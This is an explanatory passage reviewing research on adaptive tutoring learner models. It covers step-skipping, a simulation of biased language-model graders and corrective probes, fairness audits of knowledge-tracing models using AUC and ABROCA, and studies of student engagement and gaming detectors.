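Students can over-practise a skill even when the estimate is correct, because most problems exercise several skills at once. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* begins with logs from 164 American middle-school students who used a tutor for linear equations. The average student simplified a division 18.3 times, 9.8 of them after the model's predicted error rate had fallen below 5%. The same students had too little practice with variable terms. Skills such as combining these terms came up about once per student, and only 6.7% of students mastered them.

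The remedy is to end a problem early when the student has mastered every remaining step. For example, solving 3x − 2 = 6 requires adding 2 to both sides and then dividing by 3. If Dilan has mastered the division but not the first step, he can stop at 3x = 8 and the software finishes the problem. If he has mastered only the first step, he does both. The software never skips a mastered step in the middle of a problem, because two skills can be harder together than apart and students need practice combining them.

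Skipping steps cut over-practice by between 0.1% and 35.7% in tests on 10,000 simulated students, depending on how the software chose problems. The largest reduction came when the software favoured hard problems, which have more steps to skip. A measure of under-practice hardly changed, at 0.44 with skipping and 0.43 without. Choosing problems by mastery made a bigger difference than skipping steps, since a fixed sequence of problems produced over ten times as much over-practice.

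An earlier study of a geometry tutor found that reducing over-practice saved time without harming learning, so these savings may carry over to real students. But skipping steps makes the software rely more on its own estimate. If the skill labels are too coarse, it may skip a difficult skill that the model does not distinguish from an easy one. A skipped step also produces no answer that could reveal the mistake.

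### A grader that rejects correct answers

In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when errors come from the grader rather than the learner model, and affect one group of students more than another. They combined a mathematical proof, a simulation and a small test of real graders.

The simulated course has 50 items with difficulties between 0 and 1. Its 10,000 students start with an ability of about 0.5 on the same scale and answer 100 items each. The software keeps an estimate of each student's ability, raising it after a recorded success and lowering it after a recorded failure. It then chooses the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate, so a student whose ability is estimated correctly succeeds about half the time.

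Students learn most from items that match their ability, and progressively less from easier or harder ones. This is a simplified version of the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. Students also forget a little at every step.

For 80% of the students, the grader is always right. The other 20% represent students who write in a second language or a non-standard dialect, and the grader marks some of their correct answers wrong. Each of these errors lowers the software's estimate of the student's ability. The software then sets an easier item, which teaches less if it is far below the student's actual ability. Both groups start with the same ability, so any later gap comes from the grading.

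### The point where learning stops

Write ε for the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + e^−z), the curve in the Rasch formula. The success rate in the log is then:

Recorded success = (1 − ε) × σ(ability − difficulty)

Suppose that the content policy adjusts the difficulty until recorded success equals a target, p*. Rearranging gives the student's true success rate:

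σ(ability − difficulty) = p* / (1 − ε)

If there are no false negatives (ε = 0), the student's true success rate, σ, equals the target, p*. False negatives raise the σ needed for the log to show p*. Since σ increases only if ability minus difficulty increases, the student gets easier items. For example, with a target of 50% and 5% false negatives, the student must actually succeed 52.6% of the time for the log to show 50%.

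The proof treats the learning zone as all-or-nothing. A student learns at the full rate when the difficulty is within a distance ω of her ability, and otherwise only forgets. Learning therefore stops when false negatives push the gap between ability and difficulty out to ω, which happens when ε reaches:

ε* = 1 − p* / σ(ω)

Beyond this threshold, the student's ability falls by a fixed fraction at every step. The policy lowers the difficulty to match, so she remains outside the zone. The loss of learning compounds, but the misjudgement doesn't grow, because the items stay the same distance below her ability. Below the threshold, she gets easier items but still learns at the full rate, so the all-or-nothing rule implies no loss of ability.

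The simulation uses a target of 0.5, a zone width of 0.12 and a slope of 0.7, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. The relevant value is therefore σ(0.7 × 0.12) = σ(0.084) = 0.521, and the threshold is 1 − 0.5 / 0.521, or about 0.040. By this calculation, a grader that rejects more than 4% of a group's correct answers stops the group from learning. The proof uses a slope of 1, which gives a threshold of 0.057. A rate of 5% is above the first threshold but below the second. Kamalov and colleagues describe it as just above the threshold in one passage and just below it in another.

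The threshold is this low because ability has little effect on success in the simulation. Even the most able student possible has only a 67% chance of getting the easiest item right, and the weakest has a 33% chance on the hardest. A small fall in the recorded success rate therefore looks like a large fall in ability. With a slope of 2, ability matters more and the threshold rises to about 0.107.

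The theorem applies only when the tutor's target success rate is below σ(ω), which is 0.521 with these settings. A tutor that aimed for 80% right answers would put every student outside the learning zone, even those whose answers it graded perfectly. Many real tutors aim for success rates well above 50%, so the 4% figure should not serve as a safety limit for graders in schools.

### What the simulated students lost

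With 5% false negatives, the affected group made about 9% less progress and finished with an average ability of 0.884, compared with 0.922 for the others. The software estimated the affected group's mastery at 0.593 and the other group's at 0.682.

Both estimates are far too low, mainly because they rise more slowly than students improve. The software underestimated the accurately graded students by 0.240 and the affected students by 0.291, so false negatives account for only about 0.05 of the affected group's underestimate. The false negatives still changed what students worked on. The affected group got remedial items at 40% of steps, compared with 29% for the others.

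At 15% false negatives, the affected group's final ability fell to 0.774, a gap almost four times as large. At 30%, it was 0.616. Ability did not drop suddenly at 4% or at any other rate. Each extra percentage point of false negatives widened the gap by 0.006 or 0.007 at first, and by about 0.012 once the rate passed 10%.

The theorem predicts that, above the threshold, a student who starts at 0.5 will decline to about 0.41 after 100 steps. In the simulation, the affected group improved even with 30% false negatives. One reason is that the theorem uses an all-or-nothing learning zone, while in the simulation learning falls off gradually at the zone's edge. With a 5% false-negative rate, the formula puts the typical item about 0.15 below the student's ability. The all-or-nothing rule allows no learning there, but the gradual rule allows about 46% of the full rate, which easily outweighs forgetting.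 Under the gradual rule, learning and forgetting cancel out only when items are about 0.26 below the student's ability, which corresponds to a false-negative rate of about 8%.

The gradual edge can't be the whole explanation, because the affected group also kept improving at 15%. When Kamalov and colleagues ran the full simulation with the all-or-nothing zone at 5%, the gap was only 0.041, hardly more than the original 0.038. A more likely reason is that the proof assumes a policy that settles at exactly the wrong difficulty and stays there. In the simulation, each answer moves the estimate by about 0.1, nearly the width of the learning zone, so students keep getting suitable items by chance.

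Kamalov and colleagues also used the simulation to test whether one early mistake can grow by itself, starting the software with estimates that were up to 0.2 too high or too low for everyone. The final gap between the groups stayed between 0.031 and 0.044, because the starting estimate stopped having an effect within a few tens of answers. Lasting harm occurred only when the grader kept making the same kind of mistake, as Dilan's answer key does with decimals.

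An average error rate can hide such cases. In another run, each student had their own false-negative rate, and these averaged 5%. The worst-affected fifth had about 16% of their correct answers rejected and finished 0.137 behind.

Better estimation reduced the harm considerably. Kamalov and colleagues replaced the simple tracker with a deep knowledge tracing neural network. At 5% false negatives, the affected group no longer showed any loss of ability, and a clear gap appeared only at around 15%. At 30%, the gap was 0.086, compared with 0.306 for the simple tracker. The network still underestimated the affected students and gave them easier items at every error rate, so a teacher who read its estimates would still get a biased picture of them.

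### A harder question as a check

Kamalov and colleagues propose that the software occasionally give a student a harder item to check whether its estimate is too low. They call the method the temporal fairness stabilizer, and it works as follows:

1. At each step, the software compares the student's estimate with the 60th percentile of estimates in the cohort.
2. If the estimate is more than 0.10 below that level, and the student is not yet at the mastery ceiling, a counter goes up by one. Otherwise it returns to zero.
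3. When the counter reaches five, the software sets a probe, an item 0.10 harder than the student's current estimate.
4. If the grader marks the probe correct, the software raises the estimate at least to the probe's difficulty, a step known as the ratchet. The counter starts again after a probe.

Suppose Dilan's estimate is 0.45 in a cohort whose 60th percentile is 0.60. After five steps, he gets an item of difficulty 0.55. If he passes, his estimate rises to at least 0.55 and his next items are harder. The software can do this without data on which group he belongs to or whether the grader has made a mistake.

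The comparison methods were three standard exploration rules, which try items other than the one that currently looks best. These were the results with 5% false negatives:

| Method | How it chooses items | Final ability of the affected group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | Always matches the estimate | 0.884 | 0.038 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Picks a random difficulty one time in ten | 0.888 | 0.035 |
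| Upper confidence bound | Adds a bonus for skills it has tried less often | 0.901 | 0.018 |
| Thompson sampling | Draws at random from the range of plausible estimates | 0.836 | 0.019 |
| Probes with the ratchet | Sets a harder item after five steps behind the cohort | 0.972 | 0.003 |

Thompson sampling narrowed the gap only by teaching everyone less, and the accurately graded group fell from 0.922 to 0.856. Probes raised that group from 0.922 to 0.975. This gain of 0.053 is larger than the gap the probes were meant to close, so much of their benefit must come from correcting the software's general slowness in detecting improvement. The neural network, which had less of this problem, brought accurately graded students to 0.979 without probes.

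The method depends on four conditions:

- The grader must judge most probes correctly, since it may reject a correct answer to a probe as easily as any other. With 15% false negatives, probes left a gap of 0.024, and with 30% a gap of 0.089.
- The cohort must be a useful comparison. If the grader misjudges the whole class, nobody falls behind it. A fixed cut-off can replace the comparison, but it left a gap of 0.025 at 5% false negatives instead of 0.003.
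- A failed probe must not harm the student. About half of all probes failed, and a real student might find them discouraging.
- The probe must fall within the student's learning zone. If the estimate is far too low, one probe may still be too easy, and it will take several to correct the estimate.

Kamalov and colleagues tested the third condition by assuming that students learned nothing for five steps after a failed probe and that the software also cut their estimate by 0.10. The gap remained small, at 0.008, but the affected group's final ability fell from 0.972 to 0.947. This loss would fall on the students who took the most probes, including those who really are behind, since the counter cannot distinguish them from students the grader has misjudged.

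It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from asking harder questions and how much from the ratchet. The published steps raise the estimate only when a student passes a probe, and in this simulation an ordinary right answer already raises it by about 0.1. The accompanying text describes a stronger rule, under which a student keeps any level she has demonstrated. That floor would block the effect of later false negatives, but none of the three exploration rules had one.

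The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, don't separate the effect of the probes from that of the ratchet. Kamalov and colleagues varied how far behind a student must fall, how long the software waits and whether it compares her with the cohort, but never removed the ratchet. Running the probes without the ratchet, and adding the ratchet to one of the exploration rules, would separate the two effects.

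A floor on the ability estimate would also make lucky passes permanent. In this simulation, a student has a 48% chance of passing an item 0.1 above her true ability. If the software never lowered its estimate after such a pass, it could move her on from work she still needed.

### Where the 5% came from

The 5% false-negative rate came from a test of three small language models as graders. Kamalov and colleagues wrote 40 correct answers to short science and mathematics questions, each in two versions, one in Standard American English and one with features of second-language or non-standard English, such as missing articles and unusual word order. They told the models to judge only the concepts and ignore grammar and dialect, and they used the majority verdict from three wordings of the instructions.

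All three models accepted every Standard English answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejected two of the 40 second-language versions, which is the source of the 5% figure, while Phi-4-mini-instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct rejected none. Two disagreements would go in the same direction half the time by chance (p = 0.5), and the result is compatible with a true rejection rate from under 1% to about 17%. In the simulation, rates in that range produce gaps from almost zero to more than 0.15.

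The models' confidence provides somewhat more evidence. On average, the probability Qwen gave to a correct answer being correct fell from 0.993 for Standard English to 0.939 for the second-language versions, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.043). The drops for the other two models were around 0.001 and not significant. A drop too small to change the final verdict would not affect a tutor that acts only on that verdict.

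The test therefore gives one example of a biased grader and a very rough rate for it. The three models had only 4 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the result is weak evidence about stronger graders. Their average rate was 1.7%. At a rate of 2%, the simulated gap was 0.013, about a third of the headline figure.

Other studies suggest that the bias is real for some kinds of answer. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, found it in real pupils' physics explanations. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, had two larger models grade rewritten answers and found clear penalties for non-native phrasing in essays, but little or none in mathematics and programming. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*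 (2026), spelling errors noticeably affected one scoring system only when more than 30% of characters were wrong. A single false-negative rate for all subjects and graders is therefore hard to justify. A tutor that asks for explanations probably misjudges students more often than one that asks for numbers, though Dilan's decimal shows that numerical answers can be misjudged too.

### A loop without teachers

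Kamalov and colleagues left out teachers, classmates and other tests to study the feedback loop alone, and they don't present their figures as a forecast for any real course. Adding teachers could change the results in either direction. A teacher who looked at Dilan's written work would soon notice the decimals, and an ordinary class test would show that he can solve equations. But a teacher who trusted the software might move him to a lower group, and he would lose far more than a few suitable exercises.

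Some conclusions don't depend on whether a teacher is present. The model of Tschiatschek and colleagues produces very unequal results from equal accuracy scores, and this one counterexample is enough to show that equal predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee equal teaching. The work of Kamalov and colleagues also shows that, under the stated assumptions, a biased grader and an ordinary difficulty rule are enough to hold a group back, even if nobody designed the system to treat that group differently.

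Simulations can also show which assumptions a result depends on, because researchers can repeat the same course with one thing changed, an advantage that Adak and colleagues also note. When Kamalov and colleagues let students learn at a quarter of the normal rate from items outside the zone, the gap in ability fell from 0.038 to 0.008. However, the software still estimated the affected group's mastery at about 0.64 when its true average was 0.97. The loss of learning therefore depends heavily on how much students gain from work that is too easy, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. The underestimate of mastery depends less on that assumption, although much of it is the general lag that affects both groups.

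The size of an effect is harder to establish by simulation. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) warns that simulations can overestimate how well a new teaching method will work, and recommends testing the method on simulated students that follow several different models of learning. Kamalov and colleagues did part of this for their probes, varying the estimator, the pattern of grading errors and the students' starting abilities. They report results under the two alternative learning rules only for the version without probes, so it is unclear how much the probes would help students who can still learn from easy items.

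Data from real students are needed to test whether the loop operates in a real course. Kamalov and colleagues suggest using logs from platforms such as ASSISTments to see whether students whose writing has second-language features advance more slowly. Those logs would need to include students' answers as well as their grades, because grades alone can't distinguish correct answers that were marked wrong from actual mistakes.

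## Audits of which students learner models misjudge

To find out which students a learner model misjudges, researchers compare its predictions with the answers students went on to give, using records from working platforms. Simulated students can't provide this information about real ones. These audits have found gaps between groups that are mostly small on average but sometimes large for a single skill. They show less clearly whether the estimates are too high or too low, or how the errors harm a student.

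### How an audit works

An auditor sets aside some students, perhaps one in five, and fits the model to everyone else's answers. The model then predicts each held-out student's answers, each from the ones before it. The auditor uses the actual answers as a proxy for what the students know, and compares how well the model predicts them for different groups, such as boys and girls.

Researchers usually score learner models by AUC, the measure on which deep knowledge tracing first beat the Bayesian method. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

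Suppose an auditor has six answers from each of two groups and lists them from the highest predicted chance of success to the lowest:

- Group A: right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong
- Group B: right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong

Each list contains nine possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In both groups, the model gave the right answer the higher prediction in seven of the nine pairs, so both AUCs are 0.78. But in group A the model gave a low prediction to a right answer, the kind of error that leads to over-practice, while in group B it gave a high prediction to a wrong answer, which leads to under-practice.

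Drawing a ROC curve for each group shows this difference. The auditor moves a cut-off down the list and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. Group A's curve starts higher because two of its right answers come before any wrong one, but group B's curve is higher after the first wrong answer. The AUC is the area under one curve, so these two differences cancel out when the groups' AUCs are compared. ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area) is the area between the two curves, so it counts both differences. Here it is 0.22.

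### Why small samples inflate ABROCA

ABROCA can't fall below zero, so random differences between two groups' ROC curves can only push it up. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that was equally good for both groups, with a true AUC of 0.8 for each. The median ABROCA was still 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The problem was worse when one group was much smaller than the other, or when one outcome was rare.

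An auditor can check whether an ABROCA value could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a value as large as the real one. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) tested this method and found that it misses most modest gaps. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between the groups, it had the customary 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Even 2,000 cases were too few to reach that chance for a difference of 0.05. A small audit that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

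### Four neural networks and two sets of students

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited four neural networks on much larger samples. DKT is the original deep knowledge tracing network, and DKVMN adds a separate memory to it. SAKT and AKT use attention, which gives more weight to the earlier answers that matter most for predicting the next one. AKT also learns a difficulty for each question, as in the Rasch formula, while the other three use only the skill the question exercises.

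The first dataset held 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students on Eedi, a mathematics platform with multiple-choice questions. The second held 166,875 marked submissions from 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. On Eedi, the marker of poverty was eligibility for free school meals or related support.

| Model | AUC, Eedi | ABROCA, free school meals (Eedi) | ABROCA, gender (Eedi) | ABROCA, gender (Open University) | ABROCA, deprived area (Open University) |
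|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

All four networks predicted answers less well for students eligible for free school meals than for other students. None of 200 random shuffles of the labels produced a gap as large. The AUC was 0.018 to 0.023 lower for eligible students. This equals the ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, so the curves barely cross and predictions for eligible students are slightly worse at almost every cut-off. Given one right and one wrong answer, the networks rank them correctly about two fewer times in a hundred for eligible students.

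The pattern reversed at the Open University, where the networks predicted women's results less well than men's but showed no detectable gap for students from deprived areas. The gender gap remained significant for three of the four networks after correction for the number of statistical tests.

The Open University result depends on which mark counts as a right answer. Almost everyone reaches the official pass mark of 40, so Dang and colleagues used 70. When they repeated the audit with a mark of 60, the gender gap was no longer significant for any network. With 40, the gender gap was about twice as large as with 70, and a gap for deprived areas also appeared. The Eedi finding is firmer because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, though 71% of Eedi's students had no record of their eligibility.

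### The most accurate network had the largest gap

AKT was the most accurate network on Eedi and also had the largest gap for students eligible for free school meals. To find out why, Dang and colleagues removed only its question difficulties. Its AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and its gap (ABROCA) from 0.023 to 0.018, both close to the other networks' figures. Retraining AKT from different random starting points barely changed its gap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

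They conclude that the extra accuracy does some harm to disadvantaged students, but their figures support a milder reading. AKT raised the overall AUC by about 0.04 and widened the gap by only 0.005, so it probably made better predictions than the other networks for disadvantaged students too, though the improvement was smaller than for everyone else. A school that went back to a simpler network would narrow the gap mainly by making predictions worse for both groups.

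The average also hides large differences between skills. Dang and colleagues examined AKT's predictions for 195 skills on Eedi and found a median ABROCA of 0.029, compared with 0.018 from shuffled labels. The gap was significant for at most 39 skills. The highest ABROCA for any one skill was 0.122, about five times the overall figure.

### Older audits of Bayesian models

Earlier audits looked at Bayesian knowledge tracing, and one found almost no bias. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) used a year of records from 5,856 students in one American school district who worked with MATHia, a commercial mathematics tutor. The overall AUC was 0.782. The largest difference in AUC between two groups was 0.017, between Asian students and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, but the latter group had only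 14 members. When the researchers combined categories, such as ethnicity with special needs, the largest difference was 0.033.

A gap of 0.017 is about the size that Dang and colleagues describe as bias, so the two verdicts differ partly because the teams disagree about what counts as small. But the results for poverty do differ. In the American district, the AUC was 0.783 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.779 for the rest, a tiny difference in the disadvantaged students' favour.

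This doesn't show that Bayesian models are fairer than neural networks, because the two teams studied different students using different software. Zambrano and colleagues point out that their students shared a district, which makes their schooling more alike. MATHia's developers had also spent over two decades adjusting its content to suit Bayesian knowledge tracing. Auditing both kinds of model on the same students would separate these explanations.

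In the same software, differences by reading ability were clearer. Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, studied 8,549 students over two school years. They classed about a quarter as weaker readers, using a program that estimates reading ability from a student's first activities in MATHia. The typical prediction error was about the same size for both groups.

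The main measure was statistical parity, the difference between groups in how often the model predicts success. Overall, the model predicted success about 7 percentage points less often for weaker readers. The difference was 26 points on a skill called "apply exponent", 17.5 on "identifying units" and under 1 on "geometric transform".

Statistical parity counts any difference in predictions as bias, even if one group answers fewer questions correctly. For "apply exponent", a second measure compared the groups' predictions separately for right answers and wrong answers. The model still predicted success less often for weaker readers, by 18 points on average. Some skills may therefore depend on reading, and because the model has no separate estimate of reading, it may treat weak reading as weak mathematics.

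### Too high or too low

A lower AUC for a group means that the model predicts that group's answers less well, but not necessarily that it underestimates the group, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If a programmer subtracted 0.2 from every prediction for girls, neither their AUC nor the ABROCA would change, but far fewer girls would reach the mastery threshold. An auditor has to compare each group's average prediction with its average result to find the direction of the error.

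Stinar and colleagues made this comparison and found that the model slightly overestimated weaker readers. In the first year, it predicted that these students would answer 70.8% of questions correctly, and they answered 68.7% correctly. It predicted 75.2% for other students, who answered 77.6% correctly. The second year showed the same pattern with smaller errors. Using one model for everyone had made the predictions for both groups too close to the middle, a problem Corbett and Anderson had noticed in 1994.

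The same thing happens with a neural network. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, trained a version of deep knowledge tracing on Eedi data. Disadvantaged pupils got 8.2 percentage points fewer answers right than other pupils, but the network predicted a gap of only 4.8 points. If its predictions were right on average across all pupils, it overestimated disadvantaged pupils' share of correct answers by about 2.5 points. This error would tend to move them on too early, whereas critics of biased software more often worry that it will hold students back.

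### Attempts to train the bias away

Developers have two common ways to reduce bias during training. Reweighting makes some answers count more than others, so that group membership is no longer correlated with answering correctly in the training data. Adversarial training adds a second network to predict a student's group from the first network's internal values, and trains the first network to make those predictions less accurate.

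Neither method worked for Dang and colleagues. On both datasets, ABROCA changed by at most 0.0015, except when they used strong adversarial training on AKT. That cut the gender gap in the Open University data from 0.019 to 0.004, but it also lowered the AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. Stinar and colleagues had already found that reweighting made almost no difference to a Bayesian model, even for the skills with the largest gaps.

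Dang and colleagues checked whether the adversarial method was working properly. With the method at full strength, the second network guessed a student's group no better than chance, so there was little information about the group left for it to find. They suspect the gap has another cause, perhaps noisier records or thinner data for some groups, which neither method could repair.

Hounzinhin and colleagues tried to remove a different gap, the difference in average predicted success between the two groups. Erasing the group signal from the network's internal numbers left 61% of this gap, because the predictions also depend on which skill comes next and the two groups meet different skills. Correcting the final predictions removed nearly all of the gap but lowered the AUC from 0.719 to 0.642.

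Removing the gap may also be the wrong goal. If disadvantaged pupils do get fewer answers right, a model that predicts the same success for both groups will overestimate them even more. A tutor that relies on it would offer them less help, set exercises that are too hard and end their practice too soon. Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend keeping the predictions accurate for each group and addressing fairness in the rule that decides who gets help. In their simulated tutor, giving extra help to the group that was behind narrowed the knowledge gap without lowering the other group's knowledge, but they didn't test this with a real tutor.

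### Feelings, habits and learning styles

Some learner models estimate emotions or carelessness as well as knowledge. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues audited programs that detect boredom, confusion, concentration and frustration in an adaptive mathematics system, and reported differences between subgroups. Zambrano and colleagues audited a detector of careless mistakes and found that it worked about equally well for every group. However, they had no independent record of carelessness and checked the detector against estimates from Bayesian knowledge tracing. Their results show that the two agree for every group, but not that either is right.

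Language models can also classify students from conversation. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues* (Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well behind the leading models, on 153 undergraduates. Each student filled in a learning-style questionnaire and then discussed an open-ended problem with a chatbot for at least ten turns. The two models predicted the questionnaire results from these conversations on three scales: sensing (concrete facts) or intuitive (abstract ideas), sequential (step by step) or global (the whole picture first), and active or reflective.

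| Style on the questionnaire | Students | GPT-4o identified | Gemini 2.0 Flash identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 114 | 96 | 107 |
| Intuitive | 39 | 11 | 5 |
| Sequential | 98 | 90 | 92 |
| Global | 55 | 13 | 6 |
| Active | 80 | 23 | 78 |
| Reflective | 73 | 65 | 3 |

On the first two scales, both models mostly predicted the more common style. Labelling every student "sensing" would be right 74.5% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o and 73% for Gemini. On the third scale, GPT-4o labelled most students reflective, while Gemini labelled nearly all of them active from the same conversations. Giving the models 60 labelled examples didn't reliably help, and GPT-4o then identified no intuitive students.

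The main problem with labelling students by learning style is that research has produced little good evidence that they learn more when lessons match their supposed style. Even a perfectly accurate label would therefore not justify giving a student a different path. Zamanifard and colleagues treat the styles only as categories for testing the models, and they advise designers to offer every student several ways to approach the material.

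### From a prediction to a lesson

An error in prediction affects a student only if it changes what the software does next. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, took a step towards measuring such changes by applying mastery thresholds to old records and counting who would have moved on. They compared six models on four public datasets. On records from ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform, a threshold of 0.80 would have let students move on in 89% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing but only 11% under deep knowledge tracing.

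The threshold means something different in each model, because slips and hard questions can keep the network's predicted chance of a right answer low even for a student who has the skill. The network predicted answers better, with an AUC of 0.750 against 0.567. A company that upgraded its model but kept the old threshold could leave most of its students practising skills they already have.

Meng and colleagues also divided students into quarters by their earlier results. In the most unequal case, the strongest quarter reached the threshold 3.26 times as often as the weakest. A mastery rule should produce some of this difference, because stronger students have mastered more. Raising the threshold did not reliably narrow the gap between the two groups' performance after passing it. Where the gap did shrink, it was partly because fewer of the weaker students passed.

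None of these audits traces a wrong estimate to the lesson it led to, or measures what the student failed to learn as a result. Dang and colleagues say the gaps they found do not establish harm. An ABROCA of 0.02 might mean hardly any lessons change, or it might matter a great deal for students near a threshold. The simulations of compounding error suggest the outcome depends on whether the errors keep going in the same direction, which ABROCA does not measure.

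The audits of knowledge tracing also treat every recorded grade as correct. If the answer key marks some of Dilan's right answers as wrong and the model learns to predict those marks, an auditor would count its predictions as accurate.

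## What engagement data reveals about learning

Engagement signals such as pauses, hint requests and return visits may show that a student is likely to keep going, but not what she knows. To find out what the signals measure, researchers have to compare them with other evidence, such as later test answers or a classroom observer's judgement.

### Study habits and later accuracy

In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, Lyu, Li and Yang (2026) tested whether early study habits predict later results. They used public logs from an app that prepares people for TOEIC, an English-language exam. They randomly sampled 5,000 of the 45,621 users who had answered at least 50 questions.

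Researchers described each student's habits with nine measures, including the share of actions that were video views, how often the student changed an answer, and how often they returned to questions they had got wrong. None measured how many answers were right. A clustering program then sorted the students into five groups. About 18% revised their answers a lot, 9% went straight to the problems, 5% read a lot and 3% mostly watched videos. The other 65% were close to average. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of students produced almost the same groups.

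Groups of students can be stable and clearly described without predicting who will do better or worse. To test whether the five groups predicted outcomes, Lyu and colleagues split each student's record in half by number of questions. They rebuilt the groups from the early half and measured outcomes only in the late half, so the same behaviour couldn't count as both predictor and result.

| Outcome in the late half | Students | Variation explained by early group (η²) | Adjusted p-value |
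|---|---|---|---|
| Staying active across sessions | 4,960 | 10.6% | Below 0.001 |
| Completing items | 4,960 | 2.1% | Below 0.001 |
| Accuracy on first attempts without help | 2,925 | 0.3% | 0.093 |

Here η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation between students that their group accounts for. Early habits partly predicted who would keep practising, but left almost 90% of the variation in persistence unexplained. They barely predicted who would answer correctly. A p-value of 0.093 doesn't rule out a relationship, but one this weak would be little use for choosing a student's next lesson.

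Study habits may explain so little of the variation in accuracy partly because accuracy was measured on only each student's last 20 unassisted first attempts. A student who would get 65% right in the long run can easily score 55% or 75% on 20 questions. Lyu and colleagues also grouped students using a knowledge-tracing network trained on right and wrong answers, and even those groups explained only 1.7% of the variation. That is more than five times as much as the habit groups explained, and the two sets of groups overlapped hardly more than they would by chance.

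The study covers active users of one exam-preparation app, so it leaves out people who gave up early. Pupils whose teachers assign the software may also behave differently. About 40% of the sample had no usable accuracy score, and the score came from questions inside the app, where students can guess and don't all reach the same questions. An outside exam might show a relationship that this score doesn't. One small group may be an exception. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the students who mostly watched videos scored about 13 percentage points below the average group, but this comparison was exploratory and used their whole records.

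### Four explanations for one pause

Suppose Dilan opens a word problem and does nothing for 90 seconds. The log contains two timestamps, and the gap between them has at least four possible explanations.

| Cause of the pause | Evidence that would support it | What would help Dilan |
|---|---|---|
| He is thinking | A sensible first step soon afterwards | Leaving him alone |
| He is confused | A hint request or an error, especially after trouble with similar problems | A hint or a worked example |
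| He is distracted | Long pauses on easy problems too | A reminder |
| His connection is slow | A delay before the page finished loading | Leaving the time out of his record |

Most of this evidence arrives after the pause, too late to help decide whether to interrupt the student. It isn't conclusive either, since a student who has been looking out of the window may return to the task and answer correctly.

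Very short response times are also ambiguous. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, cite research that links answers given in under five seconds to guessing, or under three seconds when there is little to read. But a fluent student can solve 4x = 2 in two seconds. Detectors therefore combine several actions, and researchers train or check them against labels from another source.

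### Gaming the system

Students game the system when they exploit how the software works to get through tasks without thinking about the material. A student might click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or try every option in a menu. To build a detector, researchers usually ask trained people to label short stretches of behaviour, either in the classroom or from the logs. They then write rules or train a program to reproduce the labels, and test the detector on students whose data they held back.

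*Emotional Learning Analytics*, by D'Mello and Jensen, describes detectors for the mathematics platform ASSISTments that researchers trained on classroom observations of 229 students. The detectors reproduce the observation labels fairly well, scoring 0.80 to 0.82 on a measure similar to AUC for gaming the system and off-task behaviour. Students who game the system more also tend to learn less and get lower grades.

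A label describes what the behaviour looks like, however, and the student may be doing something else. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, asked ten university students to say their thoughts aloud while they used a chemistry tutor. The researchers cut the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and labelled 39 of them as gaming. Two people who labelled the same 100 clips agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

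Students talked more during the gaming clips, averaging 105 words compared with 74 in the others. They were reading or working through information in 46% of the gaming clips and 24% of the others, but they planned less often in the gaming clips. One student read out a hint about molecular weight, wondered aloud what it meant, and typed the number in to see what would happen. He was paying attention but relied on the hint instead of a plan.

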